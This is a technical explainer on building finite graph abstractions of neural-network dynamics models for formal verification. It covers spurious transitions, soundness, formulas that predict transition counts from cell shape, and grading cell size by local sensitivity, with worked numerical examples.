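# Nonuniform Cells and Cell Shape in Finite Abstractions of Neural Dynamics Models

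## What is a finite abstraction of a neural dynamics model, and when is a transition spurious?

A neural dynamics model is a neural network that predicts a system's next state from its current state. The current state $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, such as the position and heading of a car, and the network outputs the state one time step later, $x' = f(x)$. Many models also take a control input $u$, such as a steering command, so that $x' = f(x,u)$. Engineers train these models from recordings when the physics is too complicated to write down, then use them for planning, simulation and training controllers.

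It is easy to run a neural dynamics model from one starting state but hard to prove something about all of them, because there are infinitely many. One solution, which predates these models, is to replace the model with a finite graph, called a finite abstraction. Each node of the graph is a region of the state space, called a cell, and an arrow leads from one cell to another wherever the model can move a point of the first into the second. Any property that holds on every path through the graph also holds on every trajectory of the model, so a model checker, a program that searches such graphs exhaustively, can prove properties of the model. Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, built such graphs from networks trained on human handwriting and used them to check statements about what can or must happen later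 in a movement.

A graph with too few cells contains many transitions that the model never makes, and proofs fail on it, but one with too many cells is too large to build or search. In *$S^3$*, Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026) call the placement of a limited number of cells a long-standing design question.

### Cells, images and edges

Let $X$ be the part of the state space that matters, and let $f$ map each state to the next. A partition of $X$ is a finite set of cells that fill it without overlapping; in a cover, cells may overlap. The image of a cell $P$ is the set of states reachable from it in one step, $f(P) = \{f(x) : x \in P\}$. A sound finite abstraction is a graph on the cells with an edge $P \to Q$ whenever some point of $P$ moves into $Q$. The graph may also contain edges that match no real transition. Some authors say "conservative" instead of "sound", and topologists call nearly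 the same object a combinatorial multivalued map. *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (2026) computes such a map from a latent dynamics model, which works in a compressed state space, because the full space has too many dimensions for the computation.

Exact images are generally out of reach for a neural network, so the edges come from something larger than the image. The construction has three steps:

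1. Enclose the image: compute a set $E(P)$ that certainly contains $f(P)$.
2. Intersect $E(P)$ with all the cells.
3. Add an edge from $P$ to each cell that $E(P)$ meets.

Trajectories may also leave $X$, so Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, add one node for everything outside $X$, with a single edge back to itself. If the model takes control inputs, the construction runs once for each input or small set of inputs.

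Most of the skill in building an abstraction goes into enclosing the network's outputs on each cell. Interval bounds pass a range of values through the network, neuron by neuron, and return a box. They take little computation, but they ignore the fact that all the neurons depend on the same $x$. Linear bounds keep track of that dependence by enclosing the output on the cell between two affine functions of $x$. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how this works for the common activation function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. If $z$ keeps one sign on the cell, ReLU is linear there and the bound is exact. The bounds introduce error only when $z$ ranges over an interval $[\ell, u]$ with zero inside it. The upper bound is then the line through $(\ell, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, and the lower bound is $\alpha z$ for any $\alpha$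 between 0 and 1. The verifier substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until only $x$ remains.

A Lipschitz ball can be computed without looking inside the network. Tabbara and colleagues, who work with known dynamics, run the system once from the cell's centre $c$ and draw a ball of radius $L r$ around $f(c)$. Here $r$ is half the cell's longest side, and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how much one step can stretch distances. Distance is measured as the largest coordinate difference, so the ball is a cube. Other tools return zonotopes or star sets, which can approximate the image more closely than a box.

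### Four cells and two neurons

Take $X = [0,4]$ with cells $A = [0,1)$, $B = [1,2)$, $C = [2,3)$ and $D = [3,4]$, and a network with two hidden neurons, $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1.5)$:

$$f(x) = 1.7 + 0.8\,g - 0.8\,h.$$

The function increases from 1.7 at $x = 0$ to 2.9 at $x = 1.5$ and is constant after that. On cell $B$ its values range from 2.5 to 2.9, which all lie in $C$. So $B \to C$ is a real edge, and $B$ has no other outgoing edge.

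Interval bounds give a different answer. On $B$, $g$ lies between 1 and 2 and $h$ between 0 and 0.5. If we treat them as independent, the output ranges from $1.7 + 0.8 - 0.4 = 2.1$ to $1.7 + 1.6 - 0 = 3.3$. No point of $B$ reaches 3.3, because $g = 2$ requires $x = 2$ while $h = 0$ requires $x \leq 1.5$. But the enclosure $[2.1, 3.3]$ crosses 3, so the third step adds an edge $B \to D$ that no point of $B$ follows.

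| Cell | Exact image | Interval enclosure | Real edges to | Spurious edges to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | $[1.7, 2.5)$ | $[1.7, 2.5]$ | $B$, $C$ | none |
| $B$ | $[2.5, 2.9]$ | $[2.1, 3.3]$ | $C$ | $D$ |
| $C$ | $\{2.9\}$ | $[2.1, 3.7]$ | $C$ | $D$ |
| $D$ | $\{2.9\}$ | $[2.1, 3.7]$ | $C$ | $D$ |

Suppose $D$ is a region the system must never enter. The model never enters it, because its output cannot exceed 2.9, but in the graph $D$ is reachable from every cell, so the safety proof fails.

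Linear bounds can remove the spurious edge to $D$. The neuron $g$ is always active on $B$, so its bound is exact and only $h$ needs relaxing. With $\alpha = 1$, the upper bound on $f$ is the constant 2.9 and the lower bound is $2.1 + 0.4x$, which is at least 2.5 on the cell. The enclosure then equals the image, so the edge disappears. With $\alpha = 0$, the upper bound becomes $1.7 + 0.8x$, which reaches 3.3, and the edge returns. The Lipschitz ball also produces the edge, because the cell's centre is 1.5, $f(1.5) = 2.9$ and the radius is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, which gives $[2.5, 3.3]$.

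The false edge also depends on how the weights encode the function. On $X$ the network $2.9 - 0.8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5 - x)$ computes the same $f$ with one neuron, and plain interval bounds on it return $[2.5, 2.9]$ for cell $B$. Such a rewriting does not always exist. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, recall that for some convex piecewise linear functions of one variable, no ReLU network makes interval analysis precise. They prove that a similar limit holds for functions of several variables, even under the most precise relaxations that treat one neuron at a time.

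### Spurious transitions and nondeterminism

An edge $P \to Q$ is spurious if $f(P)$ and $Q$ have no point in common. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, attribute all such edges to the enclosure of $f(P)$ intersecting $Q$ when $f(P)$ itself does not. With exact images, there would be no spurious edges. *Morse Graphs* (2022), a work on robot controllers, calls the graph that exact images would produce the minimal outer approximation and contrasts it with the larger graph obtained from a Lipschitz constant.

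Even the minimal graph usually has cells with several outgoing edges. In the example, cell $A$ has edges to both $B$ and $C$, even though its interval enclosure is already tight, because points below $x = 0.375$ move to $B$ and the others to $C$. The model is deterministic, but grouping states makes the graph nondeterministic because a node specifies only that the state is somewhere in $A$. Tighter bounds cannot remove this nondeterminism, but splitting $A$ at 0.375 will if the images are computed exactly.

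Spurious transitions and nondeterminism are easy to confuse, partly because smaller cells tend to reduce both and partly because each spurious edge adds to a cell's count of successors. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) reports that, on systems with known dynamics, tighter local enclosures gave fewer spurious transitions and a lower degree of nondeterminism. "Nondeterminism" there covers false edges as well as real ones. The difference matters when choosing cells, because one cannot tell from the number of edges whether to tighten the bounds or split a cell again.

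Enough cuts can sometimes remove nondeterminism altogether. A bisimulation is a grouping in which all the states in a cell behave alike when their behavior is described only by the cells they visit. *Bisimulation Learning* (2024) proves that a deterministic system grouped this way has a deterministic graph, for a version of bisimulation that ignores how long a trajectory stays in a cell. But a system with an infinite state space may have no finite bisimulation, as *Formal Methods for Adaptive Control of Dynamical Systems* (2017) points out.

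If the abstraction is still nondeterministic, a path can be spurious even though each of its edges is real. In a small discrete example from *Correctness Kernels of Abstract Interpretations* (2009), state 1 leads into a block of four states and the block leads to state 7, but no run goes from 1 through the block to 7, because the states entered from 1 are not the ones that lead to 7. Self-loops can also create spurious paths. If $x' = x + 0.3$ and a cell has width 1, some points stay in the cell for a step, so the self-loop is real. But the graph then has a path that stays in the cell forever, which no trajectory does, so the graph can't be used to prove that the system eventually reaches another cell.

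### Why the choice of cells cannot break soundness

For any point $x$ in a cell $P$, the successor $f(x)$ lies in the image $f(P)$ and hence in the enclosure $E(P)$. It also lies in some $Q$, either a cell or the outside node, because together these cover the space. So $Q$ meets $E(P)$, and the third step has added the edge $P \to Q$. The same argument applies at every step, so every trajectory of the model follows a path in the graph.

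This argument doesn't depend on the size of the cells, their shape or the rule that produced them. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, therefore state the inclusion of trajectories for any partition. Peper, Gast and colleagues rely on the same fact when they use gradient descent to move the lines of a grid. They prove that the graph is sound at every setting of the parameters, so optimisation can't make it unsound. Their enclosure requires $f$ to be twice differentiable, which rules out ReLU networks, but this requirement doesn't restrict the cells. Even a single cell covering all of $X$ gives a sound graph, though almost nothing can be inferred from it.

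A bad splitting rule therefore wastes cells but does no other harm. A splitting rule can use samples, heuristics or guesswork. Yang and colleagues repeatedly bisect the longest cell and keep the cut if sampled states are spread evenly enough over both halves. Their rule doesn't need a guarantee, and has none, because the edges come from a separate reachability computation on the network.

Soundness can also fail if the cells don't cover the space or if the Lipschitz constant is only an estimate, which *Morse Graphs* describes as the usual situation in practice. Deleting edges is risky too. Yang and colleagues drop some self-loops based on an assumption about how long sampled trajectories stay in a cell, but a sample can miss a trajectory that stays longer. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues describe a safer test that encloses the image of the cell, keeps the part that still lies inside the cell,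 and repeats the process on that part. If nothing remains after $K$ rounds, every trajectory has left the cell within $K$ steps and the self-loop can be removed.

This soundness applies to the network, not to the physical system it models. Applying a conclusion to the physical system requires a bound $\epsilon$ on the difference between the two. Yang and colleagues show that if the enclosure of a cell's image lies inside a target cell with a margin of at least $\epsilon$ on every side, the physical system makes the same transition.

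### Splitting before or after a property is known

A priori splitting chooses the cells from the model alone, before a property is specified. Examples include the sample-based bisection of Yang and colleagues and moving grid lines by gradient descent. Property-driven refinement starts from a failed or inconclusive check. In counterexample-guided refinement, the model checker returns a path that violates the property; if no real trajectory follows that path, the algorithm splits a cell on it and repeats the check. Tabbara and colleagues split the cells they could not yet classify as able or unable to reach a target safely. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe halves only the boxes for which its bounds are inconclusive.

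Property-driven refinement places cells to suit one property, and a new property may need them elsewhere. An a priori partition has to work for any property. Some methods combine the two approaches. In *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) choose which cell to split by how uncertain the property still is there, but they choose the direction of the cut from the linear bounds on the network, which do not depend on the property.

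### Models with noise

Adams and colleagues study models of the form $x' = f(x) + v$, where $v$ is Gaussian noise and a controller can switch between several networks $f$. Noise of this kind can carry the state from any cell to any other, so a yes-or-no edge no longer conveys much. What matters is the probability of each move, and that probability differs from point to point within a cell. An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) therefore stores, for each pair of cells and each control action, a lower and an upper bound on it:

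$$\check P(P,Q) \le \min_{x \in P} \Pr(x' \in Q \mid x), \qquad \hat P(P,Q) \ge \max_{x \in P} \Pr(x' \in Q \mid x).$$

A checker then assumes that at every step an adversary picks the worst probabilities the intervals permit. This gives a guaranteed range for the probability that the property holds.

Loose enclosures now produce wider probability intervals. If we add noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the four-cell model, the exact image $[2.5, 2.9]$ gives a probability between 0.006 and 0.309 of moving from $B$ to $D$. The interval enclosure $[2.1, 3.3]$ widens this range to between nearly 0 and 0.933. The exact image still gives a range because points near the left end of $B$ are less likely to land in $D$ than points near the middle. This remaining width is the counterpart of nondeterminism, and only the additional width comes from the loose enclosure.

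An IMDP can also be loose for a reason unrelated to the network. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) give a linear system in which the noise sends the state into the union of two neighbouring cells with probability at least 1/5. Neither cell is guaranteed any of that probability, so both lower bounds are zero, and the adversary may assign the pair zero probability. They fix this by adding bounds on groups of cells, without changing the partition.

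## How do the size and proportions of cells set the number of transitions?

The time and memory an abstraction needs grow with its number of transitions, which is usually many times its number of cells. In *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions*, Weber, Rungger and Reissig (2017) derived a formula that predicts the number of transitions from the cells' side lengths before the graph is built. They studied controlled systems with known differential equations, sampled at fixed time steps, and gave every cell the same box shape. The only change needed to apply the formula to neural dynamics models is to substitute a bound on the network's derivatives.

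### Counting the cells that one image meets

Let each cell be a box with sides $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_n$. If two states in a cell differ by $d_j$ in each coordinate $j$, their successors after one step differ by at most $\sum_j G_{ij} d_j$ in coordinate $i$, where $G$ is the growth matrix. Let $v_i$ bound the effect of disturbances on coordinate $i$, and let $z_i$ bound the measurement error in that coordinate.

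1. Every state in the cell lies within $\eta_j/2$ of the cell's centre in coordinate $j$, or within $\eta_j/2 + z_j$ if we allow for measurement error. One step later it lies within $r_i = \sum_j G_{ij}(\eta_j/2 + z_j) + v_i$ of the point $c$ to which the centre moves.
2. A cell with centre $c'$ is a successor if it overlaps this range on every axis, again allowing for measurement error. That happens when $|c'_i - c_i| \le r_i + \eta_i/2 + z_i$ for every $i$.
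3. The successors are therefore the cells whose centres lie in a box around $c$. Its width along axis $i$ is $2r_i + \eta_i + 2z_i$, which equals $p_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\eta_j$ if we write $A = I + G$ and $p = 2(Az + v)$.
4. Cell centres are $\eta_i$ apart along axis $i$. An interval 2.5 spacings long contains two or three of them, and 2.5 on average if it falls at a random position. The average is always the width divided by the spacing, and the averages for the different axes multiply.

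The expected number of successors of a cell, for one control input, is

$$E(\eta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\,\eta_j}{\eta_i}.$$

Only the fourth step is a guess, because it treats $c$ as randomly placed relative to the grid, independently on each axis, while a deterministic model fixes its position. Over millions of cells, the positions usually spread out enough for the average to hold. An exception would be a system that shifts every state by a whole number of cells.

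The identity matrix in $A$ comes from the term $\eta_i/2$ in the second step, which is there because images do not line up with the grid. If $f$ only shifts the state, then $G = I$ and the image is the same size as the cell. At a random offset, the image overlaps two cells along each axis, so it meets $2^n$ cells in $n$ dimensions, or 16 in four, whatever the cells' size or proportions. If $f$ instead sends the whole cell to a single point, then $G = 0$ and $E = 1$.

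Misalignment can be more harmful in methods that work backwards from a target. In an example from *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (2024), a controller may use an action in a cell only if the action can steer every point of that cell to the target. The states that can reach the target form a square the same size as a cell, but the square is offset from the grid by half a cell along one axis. It therefore contains no whole cell, and the controller cannot use the action in any cell. The action becomes available once the target also includes a neighbouring cell.

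### The growth matrix of a network

For a discrete-time model, $G_{ij}$ can be any number that is at least $|\partial f_i/\partial x_j|$ everywhere on the cell, because the change in $f_i$ between two states of the cell is the integral of its derivative along the straight line between them. *TIRA* (2019), a toolbox that encloses reachable sets in boxes, requires similar information for discrete-time systems, namely a lower and an upper bound on each entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of these partial derivatives. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that bounding the Jacobian requires knowledge of the model. This is an obstacle for an unknown physical system but not for a trained network, whose weights are available.

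*Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026) describes one way to compute the bounds. The algorithm first passes the cell forward through the network to find the range of inputs that each neuron can receive. It then works backwards from the output, multiplying the weight matrices by the range of slopes that each activation function can have, all in interval arithmetic. For a ReLU neuron, the slope is 1 if the neuron is always active on the cell and 0 if it is always inactive. Otherwise, the slope range is the whole interval from 0 to 1. $G_{ij}$ is the larger of the absolute values of the lower and upper bounds on the corresponding Jacobian entry.

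In the four-cell model from the previous section, both neurons are active on cell $C$, so the slope of $f$ is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$. The growth matrix is therefore zero, and the enclosure shrinks to the single point 2.9. Interval bounds on the output gave $[2.1, 3.7]$ and a spurious edge to $D$. On cell $B$ the second neuron switches on partway through the cell, so the slope may be anything from 0 to 0.8, and the formula predicts 1.8 successors.

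### The same area in a different shape

Take a model with two state variables, no disturbance and no measurement error, and suppose that its Jacobian has rows $(1, -4)$ and $(0.25, 1)$. The second variable affects the first strongly, while the first has little effect on the second. The absolute values of the entries give

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 0.25 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E(\eta) = \frac{2\eta_1 + 4\eta_2}{\eta_1} \cdot \frac{0.25\,\eta_1 + 2\eta_2}{\eta_2}.$$

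Square cells of side 1 have $6 \times 2.25 = 13.5$ expected successors each. Cells of 2 by 0.5 have the same area, so the grid contains the same number of cells, but each has only $3 \times 3 = 9$ expected successors.

Some of these successors are real and some are spurious. To separate them, we count the cells that meet the exact image, which is a parallelogram. A cell meets the parallelogram exactly when the cell's centre lies in the Minkowski sum of the parallelogram and a cell centred at the origin, which is the set of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other. If the grid is offset at random, the average number of cell centres in a region is the region's area divided by the area of a cell. If $\rho = \eta_1/\eta_2$ is the ratio of the cell's sides, the parallelogram therefore gives $5 + 0.25\rho + 4/\rho$ successors on average, compared with $5 + 0.5\rho + 8/\rho$ for the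 box around it.

| | Cells of 1 × 1 | Cells of 2 × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the image | 5 × 1.25 | 4 × 1 |
| Expected successors, box | 13.5 | 9 |
| Expected successors, exact parallelogram | 9.25 | 7 |
| Expected spurious successors | 4.25 | 2 |

Stretching the cells removes 2.25 spurious edges and 2.25 real ones per cell. The real ones disappear because the image of a stretched cell overlaps fewer cells, so the graph is less nondeterministic as well as more accurate. Both counts are lowest at $\rho = 4$ here. In general, the ratio given by the formula differs slightly from the one that minimises spurious edges, because the formula minimises the total number of edges.

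It also ignores the signs of the Jacobian's entries. If we change $-4$ to $4$, the parallelogram collapses to a line segment and the exact counts fall to 7.25 and 5. The box counts remain 13.5 and 9, so the stretched cells now have four spurious successors each. Removing them requires a tighter description of the image than a box.

Peper, Kapadia and colleagues provide an independent check of these counts. They measured the mean number of successors per cell for a linear system, using a 100 by 100 grid of square cells and a matrix with rows $(0.8, -0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.8)$. The formula predicts $2.1^2 = 4.41$ successors for boxes, and the Minkowski sum predicts 3.93 for exact images. The measured means were 4.07 with boxes and 3.64 with polytopes, which are exact for a linear system. Most of the gap arises because about 7.7% of the state space moves outside the grid in one step. Scaling the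 predictions down by that share gives 4.07 and 3.63. When Peper, Kapadia and colleagues built the edges from random samples instead, they counted 3.27 per cell, so sampling had missed about a tenth of the real edges.

### Finding the best proportions

A cell should be short along a variable whose deviations spread into the others and long along a variable that receives them. In the example, the entry 4 means that deviations in the second variable spread into the first, so the best cells are short in the second and long in the first.

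For more variables, the task is to minimise $E$ over all boxes of a fixed volume. This problem is not convex in the sides, so an optimiser could get stuck at a poor local minimum. Weber and colleagues solve it by working with the logarithms of the sides. Each factor of $E$ then becomes a sum of exponentials with nonnegative coefficients, and the product of these sums is convex. The fixed volume becomes a linear constraint because the logarithms must add up to a constant. Standard numerical methods can then find the global minimum, even with upper or lower limits on individual sides.

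They also prove exactly when there is one best shape. Draw an arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$ if $A_{ij} > 0$, that is, if the bound lets $j$ influence the next value of $i$. The optimum exists and is unique if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the arrows lead from every variable to every other, directly or through intermediate variables;
- from every variable, the arrows lead to one with $p_i > 0$, or the variable has $p_i > 0$ itself.

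Both conditions fail for a position that moves with constant velocity, $x_1' = x_1 + \tau x_2$ and $x_2' = x_2$, with $p = 0$. Here $E = 2(2 + \tau\eta_2/\eta_1)$, which falls towards 4 without reaching it as the cells get longer in position and thinner in velocity. An optimiser would therefore stretch the cells indefinitely unless a side length were capped. An error bound on the velocity also prevents this, because very thin cells then raise $E$. The second condition holds for any dynamics if every variable has some measurement error, or if every output of a network has an error bound.

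When $p = 0$, the problem is an old one in matrix theory. Idel (2016), in *A review of matrix scaling and Sinkhorn's normal form*, traces it to work by Djoković and London around 1970. Each side of the cell contributes a share, $A_{ij}\eta_j / \sum_k A_{ik}\eta_k$, of the width in the numerator of each factor. The shares in each row add up to 1 by construction, and the shape is optimal when those in each column do too. For the square cells above, the column sums are 4/9 and 14/9, so the second side contributes too much and should be shorter. For cells of 2 by 0.5, both sums are 1. Idel describes a simple algorithm that finds such a balance by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the matrix until both sets of sums are correct.

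Reshaping cells cannot help every system. If the model rotates the state plane, each variable spreads into the other equally, and squares are already the best boxes. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) gives the example of a harmonic oscillator whose state moves in circles and must avoid an obstacle. On a grid of unit squares, the unsafe region grows until it includes every cell, so no safe strategy exists at the level of cells. The paper instead changes the coordinates, because few trajectories run parallel to the axes of a rectangular grid.

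### The double-pendulum experiment

Weber and colleagues tested the method on two poles joined end to end and mounted on a cart. The state consists of the two angles and their velocities, and the control input is the cart's acceleration, which they limited to five values. The task was to start with both poles hanging down and swing the outer one upright while the inner one hangs. They compared a grid that divides each axis into 118 equal intervals with a grid of optimised cells of almost exactly the same volume.

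| | Equal divisions | Optimised proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 194 million | 193 million |
| Side in inner angle | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Side in outer angle | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| Side in each velocity | 0.097 | 0.17 |
| Predicted transitions | 54.6 billion | 30.0 billion |
| Actual transitions | 55.7 billion | 30.3 billion |
| Computing time | 2.5 hours | 73 minutes |
| Memory | 206 GB | 134 GB |
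| Control problem solvable | no | yes |

The optimised grid had 46% fewer transitions and took 51% less time and 35% less memory. Weber and colleagues also built abstractions with several other proportions, and the prediction error stayed below 2%. This accuracy makes the method practical, because evaluating the formula for a candidate shape takes almost no computation, while building the graph takes hours.

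The number of successors per cell and input fell from about 57 to 31. A pure shift in four dimensions would already give 16, so reshaping the cells removed more than half of the excess over 16. A further reduction may have been possible, because Weber and colleagues capped every side at 0.17 and both velocity sides ended up at the cap.

They attribute the control problem becoming solvable to the smaller number of spurious transitions. This is plausible, but the new grid is also three times as fine in the outer angle, the variable the task has to control, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. It also tests only one system, with known equations and no neural network. Equal divisions are a natural default for the baseline, but they depend on the units and ranges of the variables and not on the dynamics, so a better initial grid would have left less room for improvement.

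### Smaller cells do not have fewer successors

If $p = 0$, multiplying all the sides by the same factor leaves $E$ unchanged, because the factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. Halving every side in $n$ dimensions multiplies the number of cells by $2^n$ but leaves the number of successors per cell unchanged. In the worked example, square cells have 4.25 spurious successors each whether their sides are 1 or 0.001.

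Measurements by Peper, Kapadia and colleagues agree with this, although they don't draw the conclusion. They built grids of 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells for the mountain car, a standard control benchmark in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The dynamics were known, and a trained neural network drove the car. With box enclosures, the mean number of successors was 4.26 on the coarse grid and 4.64 on the fine one. For a steered vehicle with three state variables, increasing the number of cells from 8,000 to 216,000 raised the mean from 8.90 to 9.62.

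The finer grids were nevertheless much more useful. On the mountain car, refinement raised the share of truly safe states that could be verified from 0.081 to 0.836. Each cell had about as many edges as before, but they led to smaller regions closer to the true image, and the share of cells with a self-loop fell from 66% to 4%. The number of edges per cell is therefore useful for comparing cell shapes at a fixed volume, but it is a poor guide to whether to refine the grid.

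Smaller cells can lower $E$ indirectly by tightening $G$. In a ReLU network, fewer neurons switch on or off within a smaller cell, so the bounds on the Jacobian are narrower. Once the network is affine (linear plus a constant) on a cell, the Jacobian is a fixed matrix there, and further cuts don't change the number of successors per cell. Gründler and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition for the network to be affine on a box, which is that the same neurons are active at all its corners.

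### Model error limits the useful resolution

With $p > 0$, the cancellation fails. The term $p_i/\eta_i$ grows without limit as the cells shrink, because an error of fixed size spans more and more cells.

For a neural dynamics model, the most important source of $p$ is often the network's error, which matters only when a proof has to cover the physical system. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) treats a network within a certified error $\epsilon$ of the true dynamics as a system with a bounded additive disturbance. This gives $v_i = \epsilon$ in the formula, so $p_i = 2\epsilon$ when there is no measurement error.

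Suppose that $\epsilon = 0.1$ in the worked example, so that $p = (0.2, 0.2)$. The expected numbers of successors are then as follows.

| Area of a cell | Square cells | Cells with sides 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 28 |
| 0.0001 | 578.5 | 559 |

At a cell area of 1, the error hardly affects the number of transitions. At 0.0001, each cell has hundreds of successors, and the total number of edges grows with the square of the number of cells. The cell's proportions also barely matter at this size, because when the error dominates, $E$ approaches the product of the $p_i$ divided by the cell's volume, which doesn't depend on its shape.

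Extra cells at this scale also do little to improve the prediction of the next state. Along axis $i$, the enclosure of the next state is at least $2\epsilon$ wide however small the starting cell is, so the abstraction cannot resolve successors at a finer scale. A rough guide is to stop cutting when $p_i$ is about as large as $\sum_j A_{ij}\eta_j$, the part of the width that comes from the cell itself. In the example with elongated cells, the second axis reaches this point at sides of about 0.27 by 0.07. Finer cells can still trace the edge of a target or an obstacle more closely.

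Beyond that point, it is better to reduce the error. *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) studies dynamics learned from data, with error bounds that can only tighten as data accumulate. It proves that, on an unchanged grid, more training data can remove redundant transitions and never adds any. A team with a fixed budget may therefore benefit more from collecting more data than from splitting cells again.

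Other errors shrink with the cells and set no such limit. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (2023) replaces nonlinear dynamics with a linear approximation on each region and adds a disturbance to cover the difference. It reports that the abstraction's quality depends largely on the size of this disturbance. For smooth dynamics, the linearisation error falls roughly with the square of the cell's side, so $p_i/\eta_i$ goes to zero and dividing the cells further continues to improve the abstraction. By contrast, an error in the trained network stays the same no matter how finely the state space is divided.

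### One shape for the whole state space

The method uses congruent cells of a given volume and chooses only their proportions. When the growth matrix varies between cells or control inputs, Weber and colleagues add up the predicted numbers of transitions over all cells and inputs and minimise the total. For a network, one can bound the Jacobian on a few large regions before choosing the cells, since a bound on a region also holds for every cell inside it.

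The resulting shape is a compromise, and sometimes a poor one. Suppose the Jacobian from the worked example holds in one half of the state space and the two variables exchange roles in the other half, with each half mapping into itself. The best cells are 2 by 0.5 in the first half and 0.5 by 2 in the second, with 9 successors each. If all cells must be congruent, the best choice is a square with 13.5 successors, which is no better than the default grid. Congruent cells also cannot be smaller where the model stretches distances more. If the cells differ, the number of successors of each cell depends on its own sides and on those of the cells it maps into, so a single formula in $\eta$ is no longer enough.

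## Where should cells be small if the guide is the model's local sensitivity?

If a model stretches distances tenfold in one region and leaves them unchanged elsewhere, a uniform grid fine enough for that region is ten times too fine for the rest. Cells of different sizes avoid this waste, but choosing the sizes requires knowing how much the model stretches each cell. The simplest measure is a local Lipschitz constant $L$. A cell whose longest side is $2r$ maps into a ball of radius $Lr$, so $r$ should be small where $L$ is large.

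### A single constant favours cubes

The ball is a cube of side $L\eta_{\max}$, whatever the cell's shorter sides are, so the counting argument from the previous section gives

$$E = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L\,\eta_{\max} + \eta_i}{\eta_i}.$$

Each factor is at least $1 + L$, and equals it only if $\eta_i$ is as long as the longest side. Cubes therefore always minimize the expected number of successors, at $(1+L)^n$, no matter how much the model's dynamics differ between variables.

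For the Jacobian with rows $(1, -4)$ and $(0.25, 1)$, the Lipschitz constant is 5, the largest sum of absolute values in a row. The two rules then give different cells.

| | Cells of 1 × 1 | Cells of 2 × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ball from $L = 5$ | 5 × 5, 36 successors | 10 × 10, 126 successors |
| Box from the growth matrix | 5 × 1.25, 13.5 successors | 4 × 1, 9 successors |

Another drawback of the scalar rule is that the ball for a cubic cell in $n$ dimensions shrinks only after cuts along all $n$ axes, which produce $2^n$ cells. For example, halving one side of a square leaves the other side as long as before, so both halves get a ball of the old size. With a growth matrix, every cut along axis $j$ narrows the enclosure on each axis $i$ where $G_{ij} > 0$.

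A change of units can fix the scalar rule. If we measure the first variable in units of 2 and the second in units of 0.5, the elongated cell becomes a unit square. The absolute values in each row of the rescaled Jacobian then add up to 2, so the constant falls from 5 to 2. In the original units, the ball is the same 4 by 1 box that the growth matrix gives. But we have to find the right units first, and they may differ between regions.

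Tabbara and colleagues use the scalar rule with one $L$ for the whole state space and refine a cell by halving its longest side. One of their test systems is a car that moves at constant speed and steers by changing its heading, with a time step of 0.3 seconds. A heading error of one radian shifts the next position by at most 0.3 along either axis, so $L = 1.3$. On cubic cells, this gives about 12.2 expected successors per control input, slightly more than the 10.6 for the growth matrix. The car's local constant stays between about 1.2 and 1.3 everywhere, so grading its cells by sensitivity would save very little. Checking how much $L$ varies before building a nonuniform grid around it can show whether the grid would help.

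### The ideal grading and its limit

Suppose that every enclosure may be at most $\epsilon$ wide. A cubic cell of side $h$ at $x$ has an enclosure of width $L(x)h$, so the largest side allowed is

$$h(x) = \frac{\epsilon}{L(x)}.$$

A cell of side $h$ fills a volume of $h^n$, so a small region around $x$ needs $1/h(x)^n$ cells per unit of volume. Adding these up over the state space gives

$$N \approx \int_X \left(\frac{L(x)}{\epsilon}\right)^n dx.$$

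A uniform grid must use the side $\epsilon/L_{\max}$ everywhere. Take $L = 10$ on 5% of a space of volume 1 and $L = 1$ on the rest. The uniform grid then needs $(10/\epsilon)^n$ cells, and the graded one needs $0.05\,(10/\epsilon)^n + 0.95\,(1/\epsilon)^n$. Dividing one by the other gives a saving of

$$\frac{1}{0.05 + 0.95/10^n},$$

which is 6.9-fold in one dimension, 16.8-fold in two and just under 20-fold in four.

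The saving in this example cannot exceed 20-fold, because the sensitive 5% of the volume would need as many cells as before even if the other 95% needed none. In general, the cap is 1 divided by the sensitive fraction of the volume. A sensitive region that covers half the range of one variable takes up half the volume, so the cap is twofold. If it covers half the range of each of four variables, it takes up a sixteenth of the volume, and the cap is 16-fold. Grading is therefore most useful when sensitivity is confined in many variables at once.

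Grading the cells lowers the constant factor, but the number of cells still grows as $1/\epsilon^n$. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) gives this exponential growth with dimension as the reason for developing methods that do not divide the state space at all.

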